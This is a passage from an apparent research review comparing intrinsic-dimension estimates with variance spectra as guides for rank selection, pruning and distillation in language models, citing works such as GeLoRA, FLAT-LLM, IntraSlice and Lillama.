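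A low-rank matrix keeps a fixed set of straight directions, so linear dimension is what matters. In the earlier example of ten circles, the intrinsic dimension is 10, but keeping only ten of the 20 linear directions would lose half the variance if the circles were the same size. The variance spectrum already gives this compression's exact error, so a nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension can't improve on it. Intrinsic dimension could still help predict which layers tolerate compression without harming the model's output, or how well a nonlinear method will work.

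Some methods already choose ranks using an intrinsic dimension estimated from nearest-neighbour distances. *GeLoRA* (2024) applies one such estimator, TwoNN, to each layer's activations to set minimum ranks for LoRA, a fine-tuning technique that adds a low-rank update to each weight matrix. This reduces the number of parameters to train but doesn't compress the activations.

Other methods use "intrinsic dimension" to mean something else. *FLAT-LLM* (2025) infers it from the angle between a layer's input and output, and keeps a higher rank in layers where that angle is larger. The angle measures how much a layer changes its input, but a layer could rotate a one-dimensional curve by a large angle without adding dimensions. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) uses a linear measure of dimension to set the width of each layer's feed-forward block, which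 processes each token separately. It reports that none of the earlier pruning methods it reviews, including SliceGPT and Sheared LLaMA, use a measured dimension profile this way.

Linear measures can also mislead, because a few large coordinates or directions can dominate them. *IntraSlice* (2026), a pruning method, counts the directions needed to reach 99% of the activations' energy. This count drops sharply in the first few transformer layers, where a few coordinates with extreme values begin to dominate. *Lillama* (2024) reports that activations have a much lower stable rank than weights in three models, and gives this as a reason why compressing the weights directly works poorly. But stable rank depends heavily on the largest direction, so the remaining directions can still matter when it is low.

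The most relevant evidence on whether low-dimensional vectors tolerate compression comes from text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that embeddings for classification and clustering lose very little performance when cut to less than 0.5% of their coordinates, or about 20 out of 4,096. These embeddings also have lower intrinsic dimension than those for search and for judging similarity, which fits the geometric account. But their variance is also less evenly spread, so a linear measure might predict the same result.

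When training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, the number of features in the larger model may matter more than its intrinsic dimension or curvature. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses the number, sparsity and importance of these features to predict the lowest loss a narrower model can reach. For Pythia-410M, the width required by its formula exceeds the model's own width of 1,024 at all three layers it examines. An intrinsic dimension in the tens would suggest that a far narrower model is enough.

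Few studies seem to compare intrinsic dimension with a plain variance spectrum as a guide to compression. A fair comparison would compress the same model twice to the same total size, once using TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension to set each layer's share of that size and once using the spectrum, and then compare the two models' losses on new text.
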